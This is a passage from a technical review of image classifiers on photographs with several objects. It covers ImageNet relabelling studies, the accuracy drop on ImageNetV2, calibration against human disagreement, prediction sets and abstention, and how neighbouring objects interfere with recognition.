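The 14.9% figure is low because Beyer and colleagues gave a single label, without human checking, to every picture for which their six networks all predicted the ImageNet label. Networks can all predict "guitar" for a picture that also contains a dog. Among the pictures that people did check, about 29% had several labels, which is not far from the 2026 figure.

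Tsipras and colleagues could find an object only if one of their ten networks ranked it in its top five or it was the recorded label. They also told workers to give each object one name, but to treat parts such as a car's wheel as separate objects. ReImageNet allows several names for one object, so a woollen cardigan counts as both "cardigan" and "wool". These extra names account for little of the difference, since 15,754 of the multi-label pictures (31.5% of the validation set) have a second box with a label of its own.

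The share of photographs with more than one valid label depends more on how thoroughly annotators look. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to label every visible object, but found that the results depended on how hard each person looked, because some objects were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings. Partway through, they changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing, though they attribute their high percentage to the original rule. There is therefore no single true share. About a third of the pictures have a second valid label if trained people look carefully, and fewer do if the second object has to be as prominent as the first.

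All these projects, except perhaps that of Shankar and colleagues, also used networks to suggest labels, which biases the results toward the view that scoring is at fault. Annotators are shown wrong but plausible predictions, and some will accept them, but they are not prompted to consider objects that no network detected. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced their annotators.

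### Networks that reproduce wrong labels

If single-label scoring mainly marked networks' correct answers as wrong, better labels should raise their accuracy. They do, but only slightly for the strongest classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. With the ReImageNet labels and permissive scoring, EVA-02's accuracy rises from 91.33% to 91.38%. The other supervised networks that Volkov and colleagues tested gain 1.2 points or less, though models that also handle text gain several points.

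Part of the reason follows from the published percentages. EVA-02 matches the recorded label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 pictures that contain a listed class. It gets 42,570 of those pictures right in total, so at most that many of the matches can be on pictures where the annotators accept the recorded label. It must therefore have given the recorded label on at least 1,370, or about a third, of the 4,150 pictures where the annotators consider that label wrong.

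EVA-02 presumably learned these answers from training pictures that were mislabeled in the same way, although the annotators are not snake experts and may be wrong in some cases. Under the new labels, a network gains credit for naming a second object and loses credit for repeating an old error, and for EVA-02 the two effects nearly cancel.

Single-label scoring can also make a network look better than it is. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a classifier would match the recorded label if it chose at random among the valid classes for each picture. For "desktop computer", the rate would be 29.9%, since most of those pictures also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student scored 71.1%, evidently because it had learned which of the objects ImageNet's label usually refers to. Tsipras and colleagues found the same ability on pictures where people thought the main object was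 something other than the recorded label. They suspect that the networks use quirks of the dataset. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube" often contain uniforms, but pictures labelled "military uniform" seldom contain a pickelhaube.

### The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2

The most ambitious claim for the scoring view concerns ImageNetV2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built this test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new pictures, which they attributed to the pictures being slightly harder. The drop looked like a sign that classifiers are fragile, since nobody had intended the new pictures to be different.

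Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, offer another explanation for why classifiers score lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet validation set. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2's pictures have more than one valid label, compared with 16% in the original set. A network that picks one of the valid labels at random will therefore be marked wrong more often on ImageNetV2. They tested 315 networks from a public collection, including the 100 with the highest top-1 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. With scoring that allowed for several valid labels, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and for 78 networks it was less than one point.

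They go further in their conclusion, writing that their results don't support the reported large decline and that networks on average do as well or better on ImageNetV2. That is hard to reconcile with a drop of up to 11 points, and elsewhere in the paper they accept that a difference remains even between pictures with the same number of labels.

The comparison between 48% and 16% is also flawed because the two figures come from different labelling procedures. The 16% comes from the ReaL labels and represents 7,443 pictures, or 14.9% if the dropped pictures stay in the total. People never checked half of that validation set for second objects. The 48% comes from a procedure that Anzaku and another team had described in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). The ImageNetV2 pictures have about 1.9 labels each and the older ones 1.2. A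 classifier is more likely to be marked correct under permissive scoring when a picture has more labels, so some of the shrinkage may come from more generous labelling.

If networks' top-1 accuracy is 10 points lower on crowded pictures, as Tsipras and colleagues found, 32 percentage points more of these pictures would lower overall accuracy by roughly 3 points. However, Anzaku and colleagues also quote figures from Shankar and colleagues, who sampled 1,000 pictures from each set and found that 30.0% and 34.4% had multiple labels. That difference of 4.4 points would explain less than half a point of the drop.

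Shankar and colleagues have stronger evidence that the drop is partly real. They scored people and networks on both test sets with labels that allow several answers. The people were equally accurate on both, but every network did worse on ImageNetV2. If second objects alone caused the networks' drop, these labels should have removed it. On the 590 classes that are objects rather than animals, the best person led the best network by 4 points on the original set and by about 10 on ImageNetV2. The networks in that study date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the lead is weak evidence about current ones.

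Other causes may have contributed to the drop. According to Anzaku and colleagues, a 2020 analysis by Engstrom and others traced most of it to a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues matched the two sets, leaving 3.6 points unexplained. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. They looked for pictures on which two very different models agree with each other but not with the label, and subtracted the rate at which such agreement is mistaken on ImageNet. The true number could be lower than 436 if ImageNetV2's pictures are harder than ImageNet's, because the two models would then be wrong together more often.

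### A metric that does not match its formula

Anzaku and colleagues report a third measure, on which the drop shrinks further, to between 0 and 6 points. For a picture with $k$ valid labels, they take the network's $k$ top-ranked classes as its answer, so a network has to find every object. They call the measure average subgroup multi-label accuracy. The printed formula for one picture is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbb{I}(y_c = \hat{y}_c)$$

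where $C$ is the number of classes, $y_c$ is 1 if class $c$ is a valid label and 0 if not, and $\hat{y}_c$ is 1 if the network's answer includes the class. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't. The formula is then averaged over pictures with the same number of labels, and over those groups.

This score is the share of the 1,000 classes on which the network agrees with the labels, so it can hardly fall far below 100%. The artificial collages that the team also used contain at most nine objects. If all nine of a network's answers for such a picture are wrong, it misses nine classes and wrongly includes nine others, but it agrees with the labels on the remaining 982 and scores 98.2%. Yet the paper lists scores between 67.1% and 74.5% for its ten best networks on those collages.

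The printed formula could produce a drop of 6 points only if the pictures had around 30 labels each, so the researchers must have computed something else. They may have used the share of the valid labels that appear among the top $k$, which would be a sensible measure. But the smaller drop they report is weak evidence until someone has checked the calculation.

### What permissive scoring cannot settle

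Crowded pictures are easier to get right when any valid label counts as correct. Suppose a network has narrowed a picture down to ten classes and picks one at random. It will be right 10% of the time if one of the ten is valid and 60% of the time if six are. Accuracy should therefore rise with the number of valid labels unless something else about crowded pictures lowers it.

Accuracy stays about level in the results of Volkov and colleagues. EVA-02 is right on 91.5% of pictures with one label, 90.7% with two and 92.3% with six or more. The researchers suggest that pictures with many labels tend to be complex scenes full of small objects, which offsets the advantage of having more right answers. The vanishing gap that Tsipras and colleagues found calls for the same caution. Equal accuracy on crowded and simple pictures may mean that clutter does no harm, or that having more right answers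 offsets the harm.

The rules for borderline cases also make the scoring more lenient. Following the recommendations of Shankar and colleagues, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) counts a prediction as correct if the labellers marked it "unclear", and discards problematic pictures before scoring.

A label can be valid for a photograph without naming what a viewer would notice first. Volkov and colleagues marked some objects as dominant, meaning that a person notices them immediately. In 323 multi-label pictures, all the dominant objects belong to one class. EVA-02 named that class 74% of the time, and EfficientNetV2, another supervised network, did so 63% of the time. When a network didn't name the dominant class, it either made a real mistake or named something that a viewer would have mentioned later, such as the T-shirt in a photograph of a computer mouse. Permissive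 scoring counts "T-shirt" as fully correct, but whether it should depends on what the classifier is for.

Permissive scoring checks only the label that the network ranks first. In the earlier example, where competition leaves "guitar" with a probability of 0.54 and "dog" with 0.44, it accepts "guitar" and would accept "dog", but the confidence remains 0.54. Extending the scoring view to confidence would require adding up the probabilities of all the valid labels. Here they total 0.98, which would mean that there is almost no uncertainty about what is in the picture and that the probability is merely split between two valid labels.

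The real photographs described earlier fit this account less well. For the dog playing an acoustic guitar, counting both "acoustic guitar" and "Labrador" as correct gives a total probability of only 0.45, and the top answer, "electric guitar", is still wrong under permissive scoring. For the spaniel and the kitten, adding the kitten's class raises the total by only about half a percentage point.

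Two photographs are weak evidence, and across ImageNet a classifier's lower-ranked labels are often valid. Beyer and colleagues scored each network's second and third choices against the ReaL labels and found them much less accurate than the first choice but far more accurate than chance. This suggests that some of the probability missing from the top class goes to other objects in the picture. Because they scored ranks rather than probabilities, their result doesn't show how much.

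### Training on several labels or on labels for each region

If scoring a network by one label per picture is flawed, training it that way may be too. Beyer and colleagues replaced softmax in training with the formula that multi-label classifiers use. They also removed the roughly 10% of training pictures whose labels did not match a stronger network's predictions. The stronger network made these predictions only for pictures it had not been trained on.

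After 90 passes through the training pictures, the usual ResNet-50 had a top-1 accuracy of 76.0%, and the version with both changes had 76.6%. After 900 passes the difference was larger, with the usual version at 75.9% and the changed one at 78.5%. With permissive scoring on the ReaL labels, the usual version fell from 82.5% after 90 passes to 81.6% after 900, while the changed one scored 84.1% after 900. Part of the benefit is therefore that the changes prevented the decline that long training on faulty labels otherwise causes.

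These gains are modest, and neither change gives the network a second label. A picture of a guitar and a dog is still labelled only "guitar". The new formula removes the competition that softmax imposes between the two classes, but it still penalises the network for assigning any probability to the dog.

ReLabel, a method that Yun and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the single label for each training picture with several labels tied to regions of the picture. Vasudevan and colleagues describe the resulting improvements as small.

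Token labelling applies the same idea to transformers. According to Anzaku and colleagues, a large convolutional network first scores the classes at each location, and the transformer then learns to predict those scores for the matching patches as well as one label for the whole picture. This trains the evidence at each position directly instead of only through the picture's single label. The convolutional network learned from ImageNet's single labels, so nobody has to label the regions by hand.

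Anzaku and colleagues found that VOLO, a family of transformers trained with token labels, did unusually well at finding several objects. Four VOLO networks were among the ten best on the study's collages, although they ranked between 56th and 69th in top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. With permissive scoring, their accuracy was less than a point lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. But the collage ranking uses the measure with the faulty formula, and dozens of networks without VOLO's design had an equally small drop. The VOLO networks also differ from the others in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels. To do that, researchers would need to train the same network with and without token labels, then compare the two versions' probabilities on crowded pictures as well as their accuracy.

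## The view that low confidence is the right answer to an ambiguous picture

Permissive scoring may leave a network's confidence close to one half for a picture of a guitar and a dog. Some researchers would say this number doesn't need fixing. If the people who label such pictures choose "guitar" half the time, a classifier that predicts their choice should give "guitar" a probability of about 0.5. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) defends a general form of this view, arguing that where annotators legitimately disagree, a network should learn the full distribution of their answers because reducing it to one label loses information.

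### Why training on single labels splits the probability

Suppose a training set has many pictures like the one of the guitar and the dog. A share $q$ of them has the label "guitar" and the rest have the label "dog", and nothing in a picture reveals which label it has. The network therefore gives "guitar" the same probability $p$ every time and "dog" the remaining $1-p$. (The other 998 classes can be ignored here.) The penalty is $-\ln p$ for a picture labelled "guitar" and $-\ln(1-p)$ for one labelled "dog", so the average penalty, known as the expected cross-entropy, is

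$$L(p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Its slope is

$$L'(p) = -\frac{q}{p}+\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which is negative when $p$ is below $q$, positive when $p$ is above $q$, and zero when they are equal. The penalty is therefore lowest at $p=q$.

With $q = 0.6$, a network that gives "guitar" a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.85. Almost all of the larger penalty comes from the 40% of pictures labelled "dog", each of which adds $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6, to the total before averaging. Training thus favors probabilities that match how often each label occurs over a confident guess, even though each picture has only one label.

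The result depends on how the dataset's makers chose the labels. If several people vote on each picture and the makers keep only the winning label, every picture with a 60–40 vote for "guitar" gets that label. The share $q$ is then 1, and the lowest penalty is at $p=1$. ImageNet's labels came from search queries, so its $q$ is the share of such pictures found by searching for guitars. That share can be close to 0 or 1 even when both objects are clearly visible. If nearly all photographs with a pickelhaube and a military uniform have the label "pickelhaube", a network that gives "pickelhaube" 0.95 is predicting the label well.

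The derivation also assumes an endless supply of pictures. A real training set has each picture once, with one label, and a large network can memorise many of those labels and give them probabilities near 1 in training. It then tends to be too confident on new pictures. Singh and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on single labels, because the loss on held-out examples began to rise earlier than when they trained on the full spread of human answers. The derivation is therefore a reason to expect a network to split its probability, but real networks may split it too little.

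### Two questions that one number confuses

A softmax probability trained this way estimates how likely a given label is to be the one recorded in the dataset. Users of the classifier more often want to know how likely a given object is to be present. These two probabilities are nearly the same for a photograph of one clear object, but they differ when the photograph has two.

Softmax probabilities can't show whether two likely labels are both correct or are alternatives. In the competition example, "guitar" has a probability of 0.54 and "dog" has 0.44, and both are in the picture. For MathWorks's photograph of the dog Sherlock, GoogLeNet gives almost the same probabilities, 0.55 for "golden retriever" and 0.40 for "Labrador retriever", but at most one of the breeds is right.

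Tsipras and colleagues had to separate these cases when they combined their workers' answers. If one worker chose "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" and another chose "toy terrier" and "soccer ball", they inferred that the picture had two objects. They treated the two terrier names as alternatives for one dog because no worker had listed them as separate objects.

A multi-label classifier can make the same distinction because it uses the sigmoid function, which gives each class an independent yes-or-no probability. If the guitar and the dog both have logits of 2.94, both get a probability of 0.95. Softmax would give them at most 0.5 each. For Sherlock, a well-trained multi-label classifier might give the two breeds 0.58 and 0.42, since each label is about as likely to be wrong as right.

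For both outputs to be high, the training labels must change along with the formula. The penalty for a single yes-or-no output has the same form as $L(p)$ above, so it is lowest when the output equals the share of similar pictures labeled with that class. With one label per picture, the best outputs for the guitar and the dog are therefore still 0.6 and 0.4. Both can reach 0.95 only if the labels record both objects in nearly every such picture.

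The same distinction applies to human labels. When each person gives one name per picture, the dataset measures which label people would choose. The ReaL labels of Beyer and colleagues come closer to measuring which objects are present, because workers judged each proposed class separately, but the final labels don't show how much the workers disagreed.

### Measuring confidence against human disagreement

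A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the predictions it makes at 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A bin with 90% average confidence and 80% accuracy has a gap of 10 percentage points.

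Temperature scaling, a standard way to reduce the error, divides every logit by the same number $T$ before softmax. Researchers choose $T$ to minimise cross-entropy on held-out pictures. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order. If the logit for "guitar" is 2.2 higher than the logit for "dog" and all other classes have negligible probability, "guitar" has a probability of 0.90, which a $T$ of 2 lowers to 0.75.

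All of this assumes a correct label to compare with. To find out whether a classifier's confidence matches human disagreement, researchers need many people's answers for each picture. Peterson and colleagues published such a dataset, CIFAR-10H, in 2019. It has about 51 human answers for each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of low-resolution photographs with ten classes. For one blurry picture, people's votes were split among "cat", "dog" and "bird".

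Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, used CIFAR-10H to test a ResNet-50 that agreed with the majority's label on 97.3% of the pictures. They chose $T$ on 5,000 pictures and measured calibration error on the other 5,000. They measured it against labels drawn at random from each picture's human answers, rather than the majority's labels, and averaged the error over 100 draws.

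Without any correction, the error was 4.97%. Temperature scaling with majority labels gave a $T$ of 2.03 and lowered the error only to 4.29%. Using the full spread of human answers instead raised $T$ to 3.18 and lowered the error to 1.51%. A single randomly chosen human answer per picture worked about as well. A transformer showed the same pattern, with errors of 4.48% and 0.85%. The higher $T$ means the network was still too confident by human standards after the usual correction. In the two-class example above, a $T$ of 2.03 gives "guitar" 0.75 and a $T$ of 3.18 gives it 0.67.

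More flexible corrections did not help when fitted to majority labels. One with a full matrix of weights in place of a single $T$ left an error of 4.46%. Tao and colleagues conclude that the choice of target causes the problem, and their comparison supports this well, because the same method's error fell to 1.25% when they fitted it to the human answers. They report larger effects for photographs of skin lesions, but they simulated the dermatologists' disagreements using only each photograph's diagnosis.

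Singh and colleagues changed the training labels instead. They chose 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures on which annotators ranged from near-agreement to wide disagreement, and took fixed features from DINOv2, a pretrained network. They trained a small classifier on those features with either the majority labels or the full spread of annotators' answers, using ten random starting points for each. Accuracy was about the same, at 78.5% with majority labels and 78.1% with the spread.

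The probabilities differed more. Singh and colleagues measured their distance from the human answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. In the earlier example with $q=0.6$, the divergence is 0 at $p=0.6$ and 1.18 at $p=0.99$. The average divergence was 0.596 after training on majority labels and 0.406 after training on the spread of human answers. The mismatch was still substantial after training on the spread, since a classifier that gave a probability of about 0.92 to a label that 60% of people chose would have a divergence of about 0.4.

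They also tested whether the classifier was unsure about the same pictures as people. For each picture they computed the entropy of the probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across classes. The correlation between the classifier's entropy and the annotators' was 0.353 when the classifier was trained on majority labels and 0.493 when it was trained on the spread of annotators' labels. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between pictures.

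These results support part of the view. Networks trained on single labels are somewhat less confident where people disagree, and they should usually be even less confident. But in CIFAR-10H, people mostly disagree about what a blurry object is. A sharp photograph of a guitar and a dog clearly shows both, and only the choice of label is uncertain. Low confidence on such a photograph can correctly reflect that uncertainty and still be a poor answer to someone who asks whether there is a guitar.

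### Good averages and bad subsets

Calibration error is an average, so it can be low even when the network is badly calibrated on multi-label pictures. Suppose a third of all pictures are multi-label, roughly the share Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet, and the network assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every picture. If it matches the recorded label on 90% of single-label pictures and 60% of multi-label ones, its overall accuracy is 80% and its calibration error is zero. Yet it is overconfident by 20 points on the multi-label pictures and underconfident by 10 on the single-label ones.

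Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which something similar happens. It has three clusters of points, two of them unambiguous. In the middle cluster, the true label is class 1 for 70% of points and class 2 for 30%, but the majority label is always class 1. Temperature scaling reduced the error against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against the true labels from 6.26% to 9.64%, and most of that error was in the middle cluster.

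They found the same tendency in real data. They grouped test examples by how much people disagreed about the answer. As disagreement rose, the gap between the network's confidence and the share of people who chose its answer grew steadily in all three combinations of dataset and network they plotted.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, measured the disputed subset separately. They recruited 480 people online to look at images and mark each digit from 0 to 9 as "yes", "no" or "unsure". About six people judged each image. Some images were handwritten digits, and others were blends of two digits that a network had generated.

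When LeNet, a small early convolutional network, was trained on majority labels, its divergence from the human answers on the blended images was 0.27 where annotators agreed and 0.91 where they disagreed. Training on the spread of human answers reduced the divergence on disputed images to 0.48 but left it almost unchanged on the others, at 0.26. A set with few disputed images would therefore have shown almost no benefit.

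LeNet was less confident on disputed images even when it was trained on majority labels. Late in training, it gave the label an average probability of 0.92 on undisputed images and 0.73 on disputed ones. When it was trained on the spread of human answers instead, these figures were 0.89 and 0.61. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that results for digits and small networks may not carry over to natural photographs.

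A disputed image also differs from a crowded one. Tsipras and colleagues found a 10-point drop in top-1 accuracy on crowded photographs, which at least suggests how far confidence should fall on them. If their networks were well calibrated on single-object pictures, their average confidence in the recorded label should also have been about 10 points lower on the crowded ones. Permissive scoring nearly removes the drop in accuracy, so by that standard confidence should hardly fall at all.

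An average fall in confidence of much more than 10 points would therefore be too large by either standard. A much larger fall can be right for an individual picture, because the average includes many pictures in which one object is clearly the main subject. The comparison uses networks from 2020 or earlier, so a current network would need its own accuracy and confidence figures for the two groups.

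Yes-or-no outputs create another measurement problem, because most of the 1,000 classes are absent from any picture. Suppose a network gives the guitar and the dog 0.5 each when both should have 0.95, and correctly gives every other class a probability near zero. The average gap over all 1,000 outputs is only 0.09 percentage points. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports related problems in multi-label text classification. The usual ways of sorting outputs into bins either underestimated the error, reflected how common each label was, or left many bins nearly empty. The paper proposes bins that give equal weight to labels that apply and labels that don't. The same arithmetic applies to photographs, though the paper's experiments don't show how well image classifiers would score.

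### Prediction sets

If low confidence is informative, a classifier can use it to decide how many names to give. Anzaku and colleagues let each network give as many names as the picture had valid labels, but this requires knowing the number of labels beforehand. Conformal prediction works without that number. It returns a set of names and guarantees how often, on average, the set includes the right one.

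The basic method uses a trained classifier and $n$ labelled pictures that the classifier has not seen. It sorts the probabilities that the classifier gave to the recorded labels from lowest to highest, and takes the value at position $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down, as the threshold. For a new picture, it returns every class whose probability is at least that high. If the new picture comes from the same source as the labelled ones, this set misses the right label at most a share $\alpha$ of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though the sets are larger.

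With 19 labelled pictures and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the position is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest probability. If that is 0.20, a picture with "guitar" at 0.96 gets the set {guitar}, and the picture with "guitar" at 0.54 and "dog" at 0.44 gets {guitar, dog}. For the photograph of the dog playing an acoustic guitar, Inception's probabilities of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.21 would produce {electric guitar, acoustic guitar, Labrador}. That set includes both correct names as well as the wrong top answer, "electric guitar", but it doesn't show which names are alternatives for the same object and which refer to separate objects.

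Majority labels cause a problem here too. If people split 60–40 between "guitar" and "dog" on every picture, and the classifier correctly gives 0.6 and 0.4, the majority label is always "guitar". Every probability in the sorted list is therefore 0.6, and so is the threshold. The method returns {guitar} every time, which always includes the majority label but includes a randomly chosen person's answer only 60% of the time.

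*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) reports such a shortfall in a classifier of skin conditions. Dermatologists ranked possible diagnoses, and the researchers converted each ranking into weights, giving a full point to the first choice, half a point to the second, and so on. Prediction sets designed to include the majority's diagnosis 72% of the time fell about 10% short, on average, when the researchers compared them with the weighted diagnoses.

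They instead draw labels at random from the experts' answers rather than using the majority's. In the 60–40 example, about 40% of the sorted probabilities are then 0.4, so the threshold drops to 0.4 and the method returns {guitar, dog}. With one draw per picture, the original guarantee still holds. Several draws make the results more stable but weaken the proven guarantee from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$, or from 90% to 80% here. In the researchers' tests on artificial data, the sets still included the right label about as often as intended. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a variant that restores the $1-\alpha$ guarantee by using a different statistic.

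Stutz and colleagues extend their method to multi-label pictures by dividing the weight equally among the valid labels, so in a picture of a guitar and a dog, each label gets half. The guarantee then applies to one label drawn from the picture, and the set may leave out other objects. The guarantee also holds only on average across pictures. If a third of pictures are crowded, a method can reach 90% overall by including the drawn label 95% of the time on simple pictures and only 80% on crowded ones.

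### Abstention

A classifier can also give no answer and pass the picture to a person. The sensible confidence threshold depends on how harmful mistakes are. If a wrong name is ten times as bad as having a person check, answering has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$, where $p$ is the classifier's confidence, and checking has a loss of 1. The classifier should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. Inception's confidence was 0.32 for the dog with the acoustic guitar, so answering would have had an expected loss of 6.8. Passing the picture to a person would have had a loss of 1 and avoided a wrong answer.

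The rule is less useful for the picture with "guitar" at 0.54 and "dog" at 0.44. The classifier abstains, and someone spends time on the picture even though either name would have been acceptable. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.98, which would justify an answer, but the same sum for Sherlock gives 0.95 even though it's still unclear which breed is right. Yes-or-no outputs trained on complete labels would avoid this problem, since they could give the guitar and the dog 0.95 each and leave both breeds near one half.

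Abstention also fails when confidence is too high. If people split 70–30 on a picture and the network's confidence is 0.97, the network will answer even though three in ten people would disagree with it. The results of Tao and colleagues suggest that the usual correction doesn't remove this kind of error, and that the error grows as people disagree more.

People also abstain sometimes. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), annotators re-examined 2,597 validation pictures that the ReImageNet team had left without a class, mostly because the team had marked them "uncertain". (Volkov and colleagues report only 1,886 pictures without a listed class. The counts may differ because the labels were still under revision.) The annotators matched 962 of the pictures to an ImageNet class. They could not commit to any label for another 980, or 38%, even with a list of the classes that people most often confuse.

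## The view that networks mix up objects that appear together

Some researchers think networks do badly on crowded pictures mainly because objects interfere with each other's features. A classifier may split its probability between "guitar" and "dog" because the photograph is ambiguous. But if the dog interferes with the guitar's features, the network has worse evidence about the guitar than the photograph contains, and the ambiguity no longer justifies the split. Most of the evidence for interference comes from adding objects to a picture and checking whether the network still recognises what was already there.

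### An elephant in the living room

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018). It tested object detectors, so its results apply only indirectly to classifiers. The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday pictures in which people have outlined the objects. The researchers cut an object out of one photograph along its outline, pasted it into another, and moved it across the picture in steps of 10 pixels. They ran a detector on every version, about a thousand for a typical picture.

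In one example, "The Elephant in the Room" pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room at different positions. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN that was among the most accurate of its time, missed the elephant at many positions and called it a chair at one. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it didn't touch. At some positions the detector no longer reported a cup or a book, and at one it changed a chair's label to "couch".

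Randomly chosen pairs of photographs produced similar failures. After the researchers pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs, the detector labelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. When they moved the keyboard, it labelled another hot dog as a teddy bear. The researchers sorted the altered pictures by how many new classes the detector reported, so the examples they printed are probably worse than average.

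To find out how common the problem was, they took 29 pictures, moved an object across each in steps of 5 pixels, and compared the detector's boxes before and after. They matched each original box with a new box of the same class and calculated a score:

$$S = \frac{\text{total overlap of the matched boxes}}{\max(n_{\text{after}}-1,\; n_{\text{before}})}$$

Here $n_{\text{before}}$ and $n_{\text{after}}$ are the numbers of boxes before and after pasting, and subtracting 1 allows for the box around the pasted object. A score of 1 means nothing else changed. If the detector originally found four objects, and pasting in the elephant changes "chair" to "couch" but leaves the other three boxes unchanged, the score is 3/4.

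At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object disturbed the original detections at 20.6% of positions. The figure was 6.7% when the researchers counted only positions where the pasted object covered at most a fifth of any original box, and 4.5% when it overlapped none of them. Most of the disturbance therefore came from covering the original objects, which would make recognition harder for a person too, but the 4.5% suggests that the pasted object also interfered at a distance.

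It's less clear how serious a disturbance had to be to count. By the formula, one wrong label out of four would not bring the score below 0.5, so the 20.6% would leave out many smaller errors. But a caption describes the threshold as the overlap at which two boxes match, and by that rule one wrong label would be enough. When the researchers repeated the count without requiring the labels to agree, 15.9% of positions still fell below the threshold, so lost, extra or displaced boxes were more common than objects that kept their box but changed label.

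Unlike classifiers, detectors propose many overlapping boxes, keep the one with the highest score and discard its close neighbours. If the elephant hides part of a chair, the chair's box may disappear, and the detector can then keep a box labelled "couch" that it would otherwise have discarded. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such changes can spread from box to box and reach objects far from the elephant. The fault would then be in how the detector selects boxes, and the features of the distant objects could be unchanged. This explanation is less likely for the 4.5%, however, because the chain starts with a covered object.

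### The cat that a detector called a zebra

Rosenfeld and colleagues also traced one error to particular pixels. YOLOv3, a fast detector, had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". When they blanked out everything outside the detector's box, the label was still "zebra". When they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Finally, they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog".

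According to the researchers, this label depended on the features in a single cell of the network's grid. That cell wasn't averaged with its neighbours, so dilution can't explain the errors. The pixels around the cat must have changed the features in the cell itself.

Even so, those pixels may have weakened the evidence for "cat", or they may only have added enough evidence for "zebra" to outscore "cat". The researchers report only the labels, so we can't tell from their test which happened.

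The change to "dog" is harder to explain as competition from another object, because random noise contains no dog. The label changed even though every pixel of the cat stayed the same, so the detector had been responding to the area outside the box, although the first step might suggest otherwise. This evidence is limited, because noise is unlike anything in the training photographs and the test used only one cat.

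Rosenfeld and colleagues give two reasons why such mixing should be common in detectors. A box is rectangular and most objects aren't, so the features a detector collects from it include some background. Features near the edge of the box also depend on pixels outside it, because their receptive fields are large. They believe that interference may be the root cause of most of the failures they saw, including many that look like effects of occlusion or context. They connect it to the binding problem in vision science, the question of how a visual system keeps one object's features together and separate from another's.

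### Crowding in people and networks

People have a similar weakness at the edge of their vision. Someone looking straight ahead can usually recognise a single letter off to one side, but often fails when other letters are close to it. Vision scientists call this crowding, and the neighbouring objects flankers. Flankers usually stop interfering when they are farther from the target than half the target's distance from the point of gaze, a rule called Bouma's law. If a letter is 10 cm from that point, flankers more than 5 cm from the letter should not interfere.

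For *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* (2017), Volokitin, Roig and Poggio trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten even digits, one per picture, and then added other objects, called flankers, beside the digits. Accuracy fell as they added more flankers or moved them closer. Odd digits reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar handwritten characters did, which suggested that similarity to the target mattered. But printed letters reduced it most, although they look least like handwritten digits. Volokitin and colleagues think this is because the letters had about twice as many white pixels, and more edges, for the network to respond to.

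These networks had only three convolutional layers and worked from very small pictures. Based on the sizes in the paper, a digit was about 4 pixels wide after the picture was shrunk for the ordinary networks, so a flanker was almost certain to blend with it.

Larger networks vary greatly in how much a nearby object affects them. Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, trained three designs on eight letters, each shown alone and always in the same place. The smallest, with five convolutional layers, recognised 97% of single letters. Adding one flanker (a nearby object) cut its accuracy to 35% or lower, and moving the flanker away hardly helped. By extrapolation, the flanker would need to be 218 pixels away to do no harm, in a picture 224 pixels wide. DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers, recognised 96% of single letters.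 With one flanker, its accuracy was about 95% when the flanker was in the upper half of the picture and 89% when it was in the lower half.

The errors also differed from those that people make:

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Flankers stop mattering at about half the target's distance from the point of gaze | Distance usually helps a little, and two flankers can still do harm beyond the human limit |
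| Similarity | Flankers of the same colour as the target do more harm | Colour has no consistent effect |
| Most harmful side | The side farther from the point of gaze | The side nearer the centre of the picture |
| Typical mistake | Often the name of a flanker | Any other letter, about equally often |

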